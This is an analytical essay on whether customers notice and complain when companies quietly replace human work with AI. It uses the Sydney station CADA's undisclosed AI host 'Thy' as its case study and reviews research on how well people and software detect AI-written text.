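# Whether customers notice when AI replaces human work, and whether their complaints check its use

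## What customers would have to notice, and the AI radio host who went unnoticed

Companies have begun to use generative AI, software that produces text, speech or images on request, for work they used to pay writers, presenters and support staff to do. *Substitution* means replacing human work in a product or service with AI output, as when a radio station airs a cloned voice in a slot where a presenter would have talked. *Disclosure* means telling customers that AI did the work. Spotify, for example, makes clear that its AI DJ is a machine, as Startup Daily's *Eye Thy with my AI* points out. Substitution is *undisclosed* when the company doesn't tell customers.

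For customers to check a company that replaces human work with AI without telling them, they have to spot the change, work out its cause and tell someone with the power to act, mostly without knowing there is anything to look for. People who are relaxed about undisclosed replacement tend to trust that if the AI does the job worse, customers will complain or go elsewhere and the company will change course. That may be right for some products. A Sydney radio station accidentally tested this idea in 2024 and 2025.

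### "Workdays with Thy"

CADA is a digital station that plays hip hop and R&B to a young audience. Its owner, ARN (Australian Radio Network), is one of the largest radio companies in Australia and also runs the KIIS and Gold stations. From about November 2024, CADA ran a four-hour weekday show, *Workdays with Thy*, starting at 11am. The station's website showed a photograph of a young woman and advertised that Thy would play "the hottest tracks from around the world", but it did not disclose that the voice was synthetic.

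The voice came from software by ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. According to ElevenLabs, an ARN employee who works in finance consented to the use of her voice, and the synthetic version was live within an hour of ARN uploading the samples. The software reads typed text aloud in the copied voice. Accounts differ on who wrote the text. Stephanie Coombes, the journalist who first questioned the show in public, wrote in The Carpet's *Radio’s Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed* that a person had to type out every sentence and load the audio files into the station's playback system. radioinfo, a trade news site, reported that AI generated the content as well as the voice. ARN's public statement does not resolve this difference, which affects how much human work the system took over. ElevenLabs says ARN is not replacing people. Coombes estimated that a casual presenter would have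 cost about $35,000 a year for the shift, and doubted that ARN had saved anything.

GovTech's *How long did an Australian radio station use an AI host* reports that the *Australian Financial Review*, a national business newspaper, put the show's audience at 72,000 or more, so at least that many people had the chance to notice that the host was AI.

Neither Coombes, radioinfo nor The Independent names a listener who became suspicious on their own. A subheading in The Independent's *Australian radio station secretly used an AI host for six months* says listeners questioned the host's identity, but the article beneath it credits Coombes. So does the trade title Mediaweek, which names her as the first to voice concerns. Coombes started investigating after a tip-off that CADA was using an AI avatar in place of a host, as she reported in *Meet Thy*, published in her newsletter The Carpet in April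 2025. She does not identify the source. Radioinfo reported that people inside ARN had been whispering about the show for a while, so the tip may well have started there.

Even with the tip, Coombes had trouble establishing whether Thy was a real person. Thy had no surname, biography or social media accounts, which is unusual for a radio presenter in her twenties. An image search found her photograph only on two of the company's web pages. No trade publication had announced her hiring, and people inside ARN told Coombes they had never heard of her. Thy did not speak when Coombes tuned in on a Friday, and an archive of past broadcasts had no trace of her for the previous fortnight. Before that, a "rather mechanical-sounding" female voice announced the next songs shortly before the top of the hour, without giving a name. On two consecutive days the voice used the phrase "old school", once for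 Beyoncé and once for David Guetta. When Coombes overlaid the two clips, they sounded identical. She still allowed a slim chance that Thy was a person, but after publication another source confirmed that the voice tracks came from AI.

According to Coombes, a couple of other outlets had looked into Thy without success. Then Sam Buckingham-Jones of the *Australian Financial Review* obtained confirmation in late April that Thy was an AI host. ARN described the show as a trial of "AI audio tools" and said it had "reinforced the unique value that personalities bring" to radio. Ciaran Davis, its chief executive, told the newspaper that the company had learned "the power of the announcers we have". Fayed Tohme, who led the project at ARN, sounded prouder of it in a LinkedIn post that he later deleted, writing that Thy "sounds real" and had real fans. Several days after the confirmation, Startup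 Daily found that the show's page still didn't mention AI.

### Five steps from a change to a consequence

For customers to act as a check on substitution, five things have to happen.

1. The change makes a perceptible difference.
2. Someone notices it.
3. They attribute it to AI.
4. They complain where it counts.
5. Someone able to act responds.

*Attribution* here means naming AI as the cause of a disappointing product or service, rightly or wrongly. A listener who finds an AI host dull and blames a tired presenter has noticed the difference without attributing it to AI, so any complaint will be about the presenter.

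The probabilities of the steps multiply, so if each succeeded four times in five, the whole chain would succeed about one time in three. A large audience helps with the middle steps, since one alert and stubborn listener among 72,000 could be enough. It helps much less with the first and last steps, because no listener can hear a difference that isn't audible, and more complainants may not give anyone in authority a reason to respond.

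Thy's listeners didn't notice anything unusual, probably because a voice that names a few songs once an hour gave them very little to judge. A tipster from outside the audience identified AI as the cause, and Coombes then went back and collected the evidence that a suspicious listener might have started from.

The complaints that followed also came from people other than customers. Teresa Lim, vice president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, called the use of an AI-made Asian presenter "tokenistic and exploitative" in a post on LinkedIn. She was speaking for performers who compete with synthetic voices for work. This doesn't weaken her objection, but it means her profession had reasons to watch ARN that ordinary listeners lack. ARN responded to the press with an admission and praised its human presenters. It does not seem to have taken the voice off the air, because a ratings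 summary from November 2025 still listed listening to "the AI voice clone Thy" among the station's gains.

Listeners who heard no difference arguably lost nothing in the sound of the show, but Lim's complaint was that the company had led them "to trust a fake person". Coombes had counted the hosts on nine ARN stations and found that Thy was the only one who did not outwardly present as white. A listener who was pleased to hear an Asian Australian woman hosting a national company's daytime show was not getting what she believed she was, and she could not have discovered this by listening more closely.

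### What use reveals, and what it does not

In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can check before paying, such as the cut of a dress, from those the buyer can learn only through use, such as the taste of canned tuna. Economists call a product an *experience good* if buyers can judge its quality only after using it. Buyers take a risk on the first purchase, but they know the quality before they make a second, so a seller who depends on repeat customers has to worry about disappointing them.

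Michael Darby and Edi Karni added in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) that some qualities are too costly to judge even after the purchase. Their example was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased. Such a product or service is called a *credence good* because the buyer has to take the seller's word. Repairs are a common example, since the mechanic who says that a part needed replacing also sells the part.

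Noticing should be hardest for credence goods because customers never feel the disappointment that would prompt them to act. A reader who buys a dull novel knows by page fifty that it is dull, but a reader of a newspaper report on a council meeting she did not attend may never learn that it left out the important vote. The newspaper keeps her as a customer, and neither of them gets any sign that something went wrong.

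Most products have both experience and credence qualities. Whether four hours of music radio were enjoyable is an experience quality, which the listener can judge best, but whether the host exists is a credence quality. Most of Coombes's clues came from outside the broadcast: the staff pages, the image search, and the colleagues who had never met Thy. Anyone with access to the archive could have compared the audio of the "old school" clips, as she did. The host's existence is still a credence quality because Darby and Karni classify qualities by how much money or effort it takes to check them, and hardly anyone will spend an evening overlaying song announcements to find out whether a daytime host is real.

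### When a suspicion is worth acting on

Suppose that some listeners do become suspicious. Whether anyone should take them seriously depends on three numbers.

The *hit rate* is the share of AI-made items that people call AI-made. A listener who hears ten synthetic hosts and calls eight synthetic has a hit rate of 80 percent. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of human-made items that people call AI-made. If she also hears ten human hosts and calls two synthetic, her false-alarm rate is 20 percent. The *base rate* is the share of all items in a setting that are AI-made. If 20 of every 1,000 hosts on the air are synthetic, the base rate is 2 percent.

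With those invented figures, the listener catches 16 of the 20 synthetic hosts and wrongly suspects 196 of the 980 human ones. Only 16 of her 212 suspicions are right, or about one in thirteen. Although she has a good ear, a station manager who ignored her would be right most of the time. If half of the 1,000 hosts were synthetic, she would have 400 correct suspicions and 100 false ones, and the manager should then listen to her.

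As AI replaces more radio hosts, a complaint that a host is AI deserves more weight, even if listeners get no better at recognising one. In late 2024, when Thy went on air, a listener to most stations who guessed that a daytime host was AI would almost certainly have been wrong. In *Artificial intelligence in media* (2026), the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the country's broadcasting regulator, counts AI-generated radio presenters among the growing uses of AI.

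The example also makes detection easier than it was for CADA's audience, because it assumes that someone has asked the listener to judge. Accuracy tests usually measure this *prompted detection*. CADA's listeners would have needed *unprompted detection*, which means suspecting AI without a question or a warning. Coombes had a warning, and nobody knows how well CADA's listeners would have done with one. There is no sign that any of them detected the AI without one.

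### Leaving and complaining

Customers who notice a decline can stop buying, or they can complain to the management or anyone else who will listen. Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Leaving is simple and costs the company money, but the company doesn't learn why the customer left. Customers who complain give the reason, though it takes them more effort. Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would have complained most forcefully had they stayed.

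Radio should be a good place to see whether customers leave, since changing stations is easy and survey firms measure audiences several times a year. WorldDAB's *CADA tops DAB+ listening in Sydney* (2025) reports that the survey that ended just before the news broke gave CADA its second-best Sydney result ever, with 14,000 more listeners, most of them aged 18 to 24. Six months of Thy had evidently not driven listeners away in large numbers. The figures from after the exposure are more telling, because listeners then had a reason to be annoyed. In the fourth survey of 2025, which ran from 27 April to 5 July (Gosby, *Sydney Radio Ratings 2025 Survey 4*, 2025), CADA was the clear leader among Sydney's digital stations, according to WorldDAB's *CADA top, Nova Jamz and Brisbane goes country* (2025). By November its audience had reached 151,000, and WorldDAB's *New heights for CADA in Sydney* (2025)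 credits part of the growth to listening to Thy. In June 2026 the total passed 160,000, according to WorldDAB's *CADA, smooth and ABC Sport the DAB+ winners* (2026).

These numbers rule out a mass departure but little else. They are cumulative audiences, which count how many people tuned in, not how long they listened. They also cover the whole station, which has a popular human breakfast host and does especially well at weekends. CADA might have grown faster without the scandal, or without the clone. Still, if ARN's managers checked the ratings to see whether undisclosed substitution had lost them listeners, they would have found no reason to stop.

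### Waiting for the alarm

That leaves complaints, and whoever is supposed to receive them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, distinguishes two ways the United States Congress can supervise government agencies. Legislators can run "police patrols", examining a sample of what agencies do, on their own initiative, to look for violations. They can also set up "fire alarms", which are rules and procedures that let affected citizens and interest groups spot a violation and call for help. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers alarms, because legislators on patrol spend much of their time where nothing is wrong and miss violations outside their sample. Alarms direct their attention to the things that bother people enough to complain, and the complainants do much of the work of finding violations.

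Commercial Radio & Audio, the industry body for Australian commercial radio, drafts a code of practice, and ACMA registers it and can investigate breaches. In its comments on the code's 2025 review, ACMA (2025) called complaints "the principal means" by which it monitors compliance. This works fairly well for some offenses, such as indecency, that any listener can hear. The same document describes two investigations that found breaches by *The Kyle and Jackie O Show*, a breakfast program full of sexual talk, and two more that ACMA had just opened. Members of Parliament and the press had also raised concerns about the program. A synthetic host who reads out song titles gives listeners no such obvious reason to complain.

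In April 2025, no Australian rule required a station to disclose an AI host, so a listener who had identified Thy as AI would have had no rule to cite in a complaint. ACMA's comments on the review mentioned generative AI only as a source of misinformation in news. ACMA registered a revised code on 10 February 2026. According to ACMA's *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules* (2026), stations would have to tell audiences when a synthetic voice hosts a regular program or a news broadcast. The code took effect on 1 July 2026, about fourteen months after ARN's admission. It is the first Australian broadcasting code with a rule on AI transparency, according to ACMA's *New commercial radio code now in effect* (2026).

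The Thy case probably helped to put AI disclosure on the agenda, though how much it helped is guesswork. The rule came after the case, and AAP's Dudley-Nicholson, in *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh*, set the two side by side. But a public consultation on the code fell in between, and neither ACMA nor the industry body mentioned CADA in announcing the change. Nerida O'Loughlin, who chairs ACMA, said that "listeners want greater transparency about when AI is being used". Commercial Radio & Audio's *CRA welcomes registration of the new Commercial Radio Code of Practice* presents the reform as the industry being proactive.

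Stations may still use AI hosts, Samantha Yorke, the chief AI officer at ACMA, told a radio interviewer. Commercial Radio & Audio's *Commercial Radio Code of Practice* (2026) requires them to disclose it, but only lightly. A line on the station's website or social media is enough, as is an announcement in a later episode, so someone listening in a car may never hear of it. Weather, traffic, music and advertisements are exempt. Streaming is exempt too, and ACMA has no power to investigate it, but it wants stations to extend the safeguards there voluntarily and has warned of new regulation if they do not. The code also doesn't define hosting, so it may be unclear whether a voice that only announces songs is covered. Simon Kennedy, president of the voice actors' association, told AAP that the rules were "not close to good enough".

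The rule gives listeners who suspect an undisclosed AI host grounds to complain, but they still have to suspect it and then complain in the right form. A station must treat a message as a formal complaint only if it concerns something the sender heard on air, arrives by letter or through the station's website form within 30 days of the broadcast, and includes the sender's name and contact details. Everything else is "feedback", which is left out of the complaint totals that the industry reports to ACMA each year. A listener who is not satisfied with the station's reply can take a formal complaint to the regulator. The Thy case came to light only through a tip to Coombes from an informant whose name she has never published, and an anonymous tip of that kind would not qualify as a formal complaint.

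## Experiments that ask people to spot AI text

Researchers have run many tests of prompted detection with written text, and the scores run from chance to near perfection.

In a typical test, researchers collect texts written by people, have a language model write others on the same subjects, and show both to participants without labels. In some tests, participants see one text at a time and say whether a person or an AI wrote it. In others, they see a pair and pick the human one. People who can't tell the difference average 50 percent, the chance level, with pairs, and also with single texts if half of them are AI-written, as they usually are.

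Most researchers report accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. Accuracy combines the hit rate with the false-alarm rate, so very different patterns of answers can produce the same score. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, had a native speaker judge tweets in several Arabic dialects. In Egyptian Arabic, the annotator correctly identified 56 percent of the AI tweets (the hit rate) but also took 48 percent of the human tweets for AI (the false-alarm rate). In Gulf Arabic, the rates were 29 and 19 percent. On an even mix of human and AI tweets, accuracy would be about 55 percent in both dialects.

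Signal detection theory separates people's ability to tell AI texts from human ones, called *sensitivity*, from how readily they answer "AI", called the *criterion*. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) applies the theory to judgments of authorship. If a scandal makes readers more willing to answer "AI", they will catch more AI texts but also accuse more human writers, and their sensitivity will not change.

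### Ordinary readers

The best-known result predates ChatGPT. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people judged self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb listings. Accuracy was between 50 and 52 percent in the three main experiments, and neither cash rewards nor immediate feedback raised it much. These scores are now out of date because both the models and how familiar the public is with them have changed.

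For a side task in the same work, the researchers asked other people whether the profiles were nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who wrote them. A rule that labeled a profile AI-made whenever at least one of these raters found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.7 percent for people who judged the source directly. In terms of the five steps, people had some success at noticing flaws in AI text but went wrong at attribution, where they relied on mistaken ideas about how AI writes. For instance, they took grammatical mistakes as a sign of AI, although these were more common in the human profiles.

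The best single estimate of how well ordinary readers can spot AI text today comes from *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 214 people judged texts from a pool of 500 in ten genres, half of them AI-made. After removing poor-quality judgments, the researchers kept 7,943, of which about 59 percent were correct. People leaned slightly towards answering "human". They found factual and highly structured formats easier to judge than complex genres, and practice made almost no difference. Two detection programs reached 88 percent accuracy on the same texts.

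Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can Humans Tell?*. On their website, JudgeGPT, 1,054 people rated news fragments on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", and the average ratings of AI and human fragments were nearly the same. This is weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests, because about 98 percent of the fragments were AI-made. If the judgments were split in the same proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell. The reported figures also don't quite agree, since 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people is about two each, but the paper gives a minimum of five. The models were also old, none of them newer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

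*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a second paper from the same project, is more useful here because it breaks the results down. Its 504 participants made 2,438 judgments and correctly labelled 58.4 percent of the AI fragments. They correctly labelled only 44.6 percent of the AI fragments that reported true news, mistaking the rest for human writing. A newspaper that quietly replaces its reporters would presumably publish mostly this kind of text. People who decided within 34 seconds were right about the source 47.8 percent of the time, compared with 56.4 percent for slower participants, although Loth, Kappes and Pahl treat this difference as exploratory.

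One might expect professionals to do better with material from their own field. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, and most of the professionals in them did not:

- Twenty experienced oral and facial surgeons identified the authorship of full-length research manuscripts 54 percent of the time.
- Seventeen people who read applications for a medical school were right about 56 percent of personal statements.
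- Sixty-three German university lecturers recognised 57 percent of AI-made thesis excerpts and 64 percent of human ones, which means a false-alarm rate of 36 percent.
- Forty-five psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI advice from expert advice in answers to newspaper readers' questions about mental health.

The review also includes studies of consumers. In a study of restaurant reviews, 151 online consumers were 53.2 percent accurate, and in another study with 80 participants, only around half of 800 judgments were correct.

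There were exceptions. Two raters of applications to a physical therapy program spotted AI-made personal statements with 97 and 99 percent accuracy, two expert poets both picked out the AI poem, and a group of 576 Hungarian readers was 66 percent accurate on stories. But by Ramos's count, only 2 of 24 results on text were clearly above chance. That count is too low, because Ramos computed the margins of error from the number of judges and ignored how many texts each one judged. By that method, a group of 20 judges whose true accuracy is 58 percent will usually look no different from a group of guessers. Most groups were probably between chance and 60 percent.

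AI voices seem easier to spot. All three voice studies in the review found that listeners did better than chance, and Korean listeners in one of them were right 75.4 percent of the time. CADA's audience might have done reasonably well if someone had asked them whether the voice was AI.

### Readers who do much better

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that some people rarely make mistakes in telling AI text from human text. They paid freelancers two dollars a text to read magazine and newspaper articles of under a thousand words, label each as human or AI, mark the telling passages and write a paragraph of explanation. Each batch had 30 human articles and 30 AI articles with the same titles. Four freelancers who never used language models, or didn't use them for writing, did little better than guessing: on average, they labeled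 56.7 percent of the AI articles and about 52 percent of the human articles as AI. Five others, who regularly used language models for editing, copywriting or creative work, labeled 92.7 percent of the AI articles and about 4 percent of the human articles as AI.

These five, called experts in the paper, then judged four more batches, in which the AI articles came from other models or from a model told to disguise its style. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once. They recognised words common in AI text, such as "testament" and "crucial", as well as formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The non-experts tended to take any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

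Wang and colleagues got similar results across nine languages. Their 19 annotators averaged 87.6 percent on 16 datasets, and several scored 100 percent on news. Annotators could recognize human texts by their concrete numbers, names and places and their local cultural detail. But all 19 were students or researchers in language technology with experience of AI text. Wang and colleagues say they deliberately excluded lay readers to find the upper limit of human ability.

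In a third example, *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) had one well-informed reader judge 120 introductions to research articles, one at a time, without knowing how many were AI-made. The reader got 108 right, mistaking six AI introductions for human ones and six human introductions for AI. The surgeons in Ramos's review, who presumably knew their field just as well, were close to chance on whole manuscripts, so knowing a subject evidently doesn't teach people how AI writes about it.

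### Why the results range so widely

Familiarity with AI writing probably explains more of the range than anything else, but frequent chatbot use isn't enough to acquire it. In a Czech experiment reported in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), how often participants used AI did not predict their accuracy. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) tested more than 3,800 people and found an advantage for frequent chatbot users in only one of four conditions. Russell's experts had more specific experience, having worked on AI prose as writers and editors. There were few of them, though, and they were not a random sample of such people. The first stood out in a trial run, and the researchers then looked for others with a similar background.

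Feedback also affects how well people spot AI text. Milička and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each passage about 100 words long. In each pair, one passage was the real continuation of an existing text and the other was written by GPT-4o. About half of the participants were told after each pair whether they had been right. They averaged 65.1 percent correct and improved with practice. The others averaged 55.4 percent and didn't improve. A few of them were wrong nearly every time, apparently because they had settled on a false rule and nothing made them drop it. Without feedback, the participants who felt most certain made the most errors, and at the top of the confidence scale they did worse than chance.

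Spotting AI text is usually easier when readers see a pair of texts, because they can compare them. In Wang's study, the Arabic annotator scored 50.1 percent on single tweets and the Russian annotator scored 80 percent on single academic summaries, while annotators in both languages scored 100 percent on some sets of paired news articles. The material also differed, so the format accounts for only part of the gap. Russell's experts did well with single articles, and the annotator who compared pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia passages scored only 50.7 percent.

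Length is a poorer guide to how well people spot AI text than one might expect, because the extra evidence in a longer text helps only readers who can recognize it. Tweets are hard to judge, supposedly because they are short. Yet Laubrock reports that people in a separate experiment did fairly well with German chat messages cut to 25 words, even though GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages to pass for students' own. Their ratings would put a random AI message and a random human one in the right order 82 percent of the time. The surgeons did far worse with about 2,500 words.

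People's ability to spot AI text also depends on the model. Zhao and colleagues gave people pairs of answers to questions about short stories involving deception or irony, one answer by a person and one by GPT-4 or, in a later series, GPT-5. They measured sensitivity, where zero means no ability to tell the two apart. When people were asked which answer came from the AI, sensitivity fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5. When they were asked which came from the human, it fell from 1.10 to 0.27. GPT-4 had been easy to catch because people relied on the greater length of its answers, but GPT-5's answers were closer to human length. A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors still separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5 percent accuracy, but people mostly failed to use such evidence.

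Experts can also become less accurate when a new model appears. One of the five experts in Russell's study caught at least 87 percent of the AI articles in each of the first three batches. With articles from o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, this expert's hit rate fell to 16.7 percent, and to zero when the researchers told the model to disguise its style. The other four still did well, but this expert had been treating informality as a sign of a human author.

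### Which test comes closest to a customer

A customer reads one text at a time, has nothing to compare it with, and almost never finds out whether a suspicion was right. *TURING*, among the larger studies, and the small studies of restaurant reviews come closest to these conditions. The Czech participants who got feedback were in a very different position. Even in *TURING*, AI text was in some respects easier to spot than it is for customers, because participants knew they were looking for it, half of the texts were AI-made, and nobody was skimming.

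In other respects, the tests may understate customers' ability to spot AI text. Someone who has read the same columnist every week for ten years knows that writer's habits, and none of these experiments measures how much that helps. Subscribers can also use clues from outside the text, as Coombes did when she looked for Thy's surname. On balance, 59 percent seems a reasonable, perhaps generous, figure for a typical reader judging a single article.

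A large readership will also include some people like Russell's experts, but the company can't tell them from the rest. On a five-point scale, the experts rated their confidence at 4.39 on average, and the non-experts, who were guessing, rated theirs at 4.03, so an editor can learn little from how confident a complaint sounds.

### How many accusations would be right

Suppose a newspaper publishes 1,000 articles and 90 of them are AI-made. That 9 percent is about the share researchers have found in American newspapers. A reader goes through all the articles and objects to every one that seems AI-made. Kalashnikova and colleagues give only an overall accuracy, so we have to assume the reader is equally good at judging both kinds of text. The reader would then object to 59 percent of the AI-made articles and 41 percent of the human-written ones.

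The reader then correctly objects to 0.59 × 90, or about 53, AI articles, and wrongly objects to 0.41 × 910, or about 373, human ones. So 53 of 426 objections are right, or about one in eight. An article picked at random has a one in eleven chance of being AI-made, so the reader's suspicion adds almost nothing. The slight lean towards "human" in *TURING* would lower both rates, but with a hit rate of 55 percent and a false-alarm rate of 37 percent, about one in eight objections would still be right.

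The same calculation with the rates that Russell and colleagues measured gives a very different picture for experts:

| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | AI articles caught (of 90) | Human articles accused (of 910) | Accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reader, as assumed above | 59% | 41% | 53 | 373 | 12% |
| Non-experts in Russell and colleagues | 56.7% | 51.7% | 51 | 470 | 10% |
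| Experts in Russell and colleagues | 92.7% | 4.0% | 83 | 36 | 70% |

Almost all of the experts' advantage comes from their low false-alarm rate. They catch somewhat more AI articles than ordinary readers do, but they wrongly accuse only a tenth as many human writers, which matters more when human articles outnumber AI articles ten to one. That low rate does not always hold. One of the five experts, who had never used Anthropic's Claude, had a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent on the batch that contained Claude's articles. At those rates, a set of 90 AI articles and 910 human ones would produce 72 correct accusations and 273 wrong ones, so only about one accusation in five would be right.

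Only one in eight lone accusations from unknown readers is right, so an editor, like the station manager in the radio example, would have good reason to ignore them all, including the correct ones.

### Whether many weak readers make a strong one

A newspaper has many readers, and their numbers might make up for weak individual judgment. This argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each member of a group is right more often than not, and they err independently, the majority will be right more often than any one member. In a large enough group, the majority will almost never be wrong.

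If five readers are each right 59 percent of the time, their majority is right about 67 percent of the time. This is the sum of the chances that exactly three are right (10 × 0.59³ × 0.41², or 34.5 percent, because there are ten ways to choose the three), that exactly four are right (5 × 0.59⁴ × 0.41, or 24.8 percent), and that all five are right (0.59⁵, or 7.1 percent). With 101 readers, the same method gives about 97 percent. A crowd of mediocre readers would slightly outperform one expert. If 9 percent of the texts are AI-written and the group is equally good with both kinds of text, the share of accusations that are correct rises from one in eight for a single reader to about one in six for five readers and three in four for 101.

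All of this assumes that readers' errors are independent, meaning that one reader misjudging an article doesn't make another more likely to misjudge it. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which covers earlier research on group judgment, gives two conditions for a majority vote to help: individuals must beat chance, and their errors must not be highly correlated. There is reason to doubt that either condition holds.

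People share some mistaken beliefs about how to recognize AI text. In the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, participants agreed with one another slightly more than chance would produce. Since their accuracy was at chance, the agreement must have come from common mistakes. The researchers then selected AI profiles that fitted those shared beliefs, and people judged 65.7 percent of them to be human, compared with 51.7 percent of the profiles that humans had written. The Czech participants tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one, and those who got no feedback relied on this assumption most.

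An invented example shows how such beliefs affect a majority vote. Suppose 60 percent of articles are fairly easy, and each reader is right about them 75 percent of the time. The other 40 percent are misleading, perhaps because the AI article is chatty or the human one stiff, and each reader is right about them only 35 percent of the time. Average accuracy is still 59 percent. With 101 readers, the majority is right about nearly all the easy articles and wrong about nearly all the misleading ones, so it is right 60 percent of the time instead of 97 percent. Adding another thousand readers wouldn't help, because the same articles would mislead them.

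For some kinds of text, the average reader may do worse than chance. If individuals are right about truthful AI news 44.6 percent of the time, as in *Interrupting the Chain*, a majority vote is less accurate than a single reader, even when readers' errors are independent. A vote of five readers would be right about 40 percent of the time, and a vote of 101 readers about 14 percent. Poetry may be similar. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers of poems scored 46.6 percent and rated the AI poems higher than the human ones for rhythm and beauty.

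Russell's five-person vote worked so well because its members were far better than chance at spotting AI text and didn't all rely on the same clues. One member missed every disguised o1-Pro article, but the other four outvoted that person, and the majority caught all 30. Readers in a comment thread don't have that protection, because they see one another's accusations before deciding, and social influence tends to make people's errors more alike.

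Software can share errors too. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who ran seven *AI-text detectors*, programs that estimate whether an AI model wrote a text, on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of these human-written essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged the same essay in about three cases at most. They did so in eighteen, so seven matching verdicts were not seven separate pieces of evidence.

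### Asking a machine instead

Detectors have improved a great deal since 2023, and a suspicious reader can now use a general-purpose AI model instead. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave such models a single document and simply asked who wrote it. On more than 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 percent of the fully AI-made texts. It wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by humans. Pangram, a leading commercial detector whose maker employs one of the co-authors, did about as well. In 2024, GPT-4o was only 55 percent accurate on prose in a smaller sample.

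At a 9 percent base rate, a tool with those error rates would catch 87 of the 90 AI articles and would probably flag no human-written ones. On recent news articles, however, the model flagged 0.5 percent of those that Pangram classified as human, though some of these may have been AI-made. Even if all of them were false alarms, about 95 percent of the articles flagged at the same base rate would be AI-made. An editor with good reason to ignore a reader's hunch would therefore not have the same reason to ignore the tool's result.

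Models still have difficulty detecting AI writing in text that combines human and AI work, and in short messages. When a person had supplied the ideas and an AI had written or reworked the prose, an arrangement a company could easily adopt, the best models recognised the AI's part only about 80 percent of the time. In Laubrock's pilot tests, four commercial models from earlier in 2026 labelled at most 16 percent of the AI-made chat messages as AI, although human readers could tell them apart fairly well. The newest models' results are for long documents and the short-message results are for older models, so neither set shows how well the newest models would judge a few lines from a customer service agent.

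The check costs only about $27 per thousand documents with GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models that did nearly as well. Subscribers can paste an article into a chatbot and get an answer within a minute or so, but they have no reason to do this unless they already suspect that AI wrote it.

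## Experiments that tell people about AI, hint at it or say nothing

Researchers can't find out how often people suspect AI by asking them, because the question itself suggests AI to them. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) instead showed people AI-written emails and asked for their opinion of the sender. They varied what each group learned about how the sender had produced the emails, and one group learned nothing. If people in that group suspected AI on their own, they should have thought less of the sender than people who believed a person had written the email.

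### One set of emails, four explanations

In late 2024, the 647 participants, all in the United States, took a survey whose title and instructions did not mention AI. Each imagined receiving one of four emails from someone called Alex: a thank-you note from a friend, an application to be a nanny, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or a colleague's feedback on a marketing project. GPT-4o wrote all four, at about 230 words each, and the researchers edited them only lightly.

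After reading the email, one group learned that Alex had written it "word by word", without a chatbot. A second group learned that a chatbot had generated all of it and that Alex had changed nothing. A third learned that either was possible. The fourth learned nothing about how it was written, as is usual with real email. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. Zhu and Molnar converted the ratings to a scale on which zero is the average across all participants and each unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings spread.

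| What participants learned about the email | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |

People who learned about the chatbot thought far worse of Alex, and one called Alex "lazy and insincere". People who were told nothing thought as highly of Alex as those who were assured that Alex was the author.

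The third group's average allows a rough estimate of how much people suspected AI once someone had raised the possibility. Suppose a reader thinks there is a probability *p* that a chatbot wrote the email. Her impression of Alex should then lie between the two certain cases, weighted by that probability:

impression = (1 − *p*) × 0.39 + *p* × (−0.94)

The group's actual average was 0.13. Solving for *p* gives (0.13 − 0.39) ÷ (−0.94 − 0.39), or about one fifth, and Zhu and Molnar report 19.4 percent. Even after an explicit reminder that the email might be entirely AI-made, people judged Alex as if the email were about four times as likely to be human work as AI work. The value of *p* ranged from 14.3 percent for the cover letter to 23.8 percent for the nanny's application.

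The same formula gives an average suspicion slightly below zero for the group that learned nothing, so the best estimate is that they had none. Allowing for the margin of error, the average could have been as high as about 6 percent.

The 19.4 percent estimate depends on people blending the two impressions in proportion to their suspicion, which they may not do. Someone who thinks accusing an honest writer is worse than being fooled by a chatbot will give Alex the benefit of the doubt and seem less suspicious than she is. An average also can't show whether everyone was slightly suspicious or a fifth of the group was certain.

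### Why silence passed for human work

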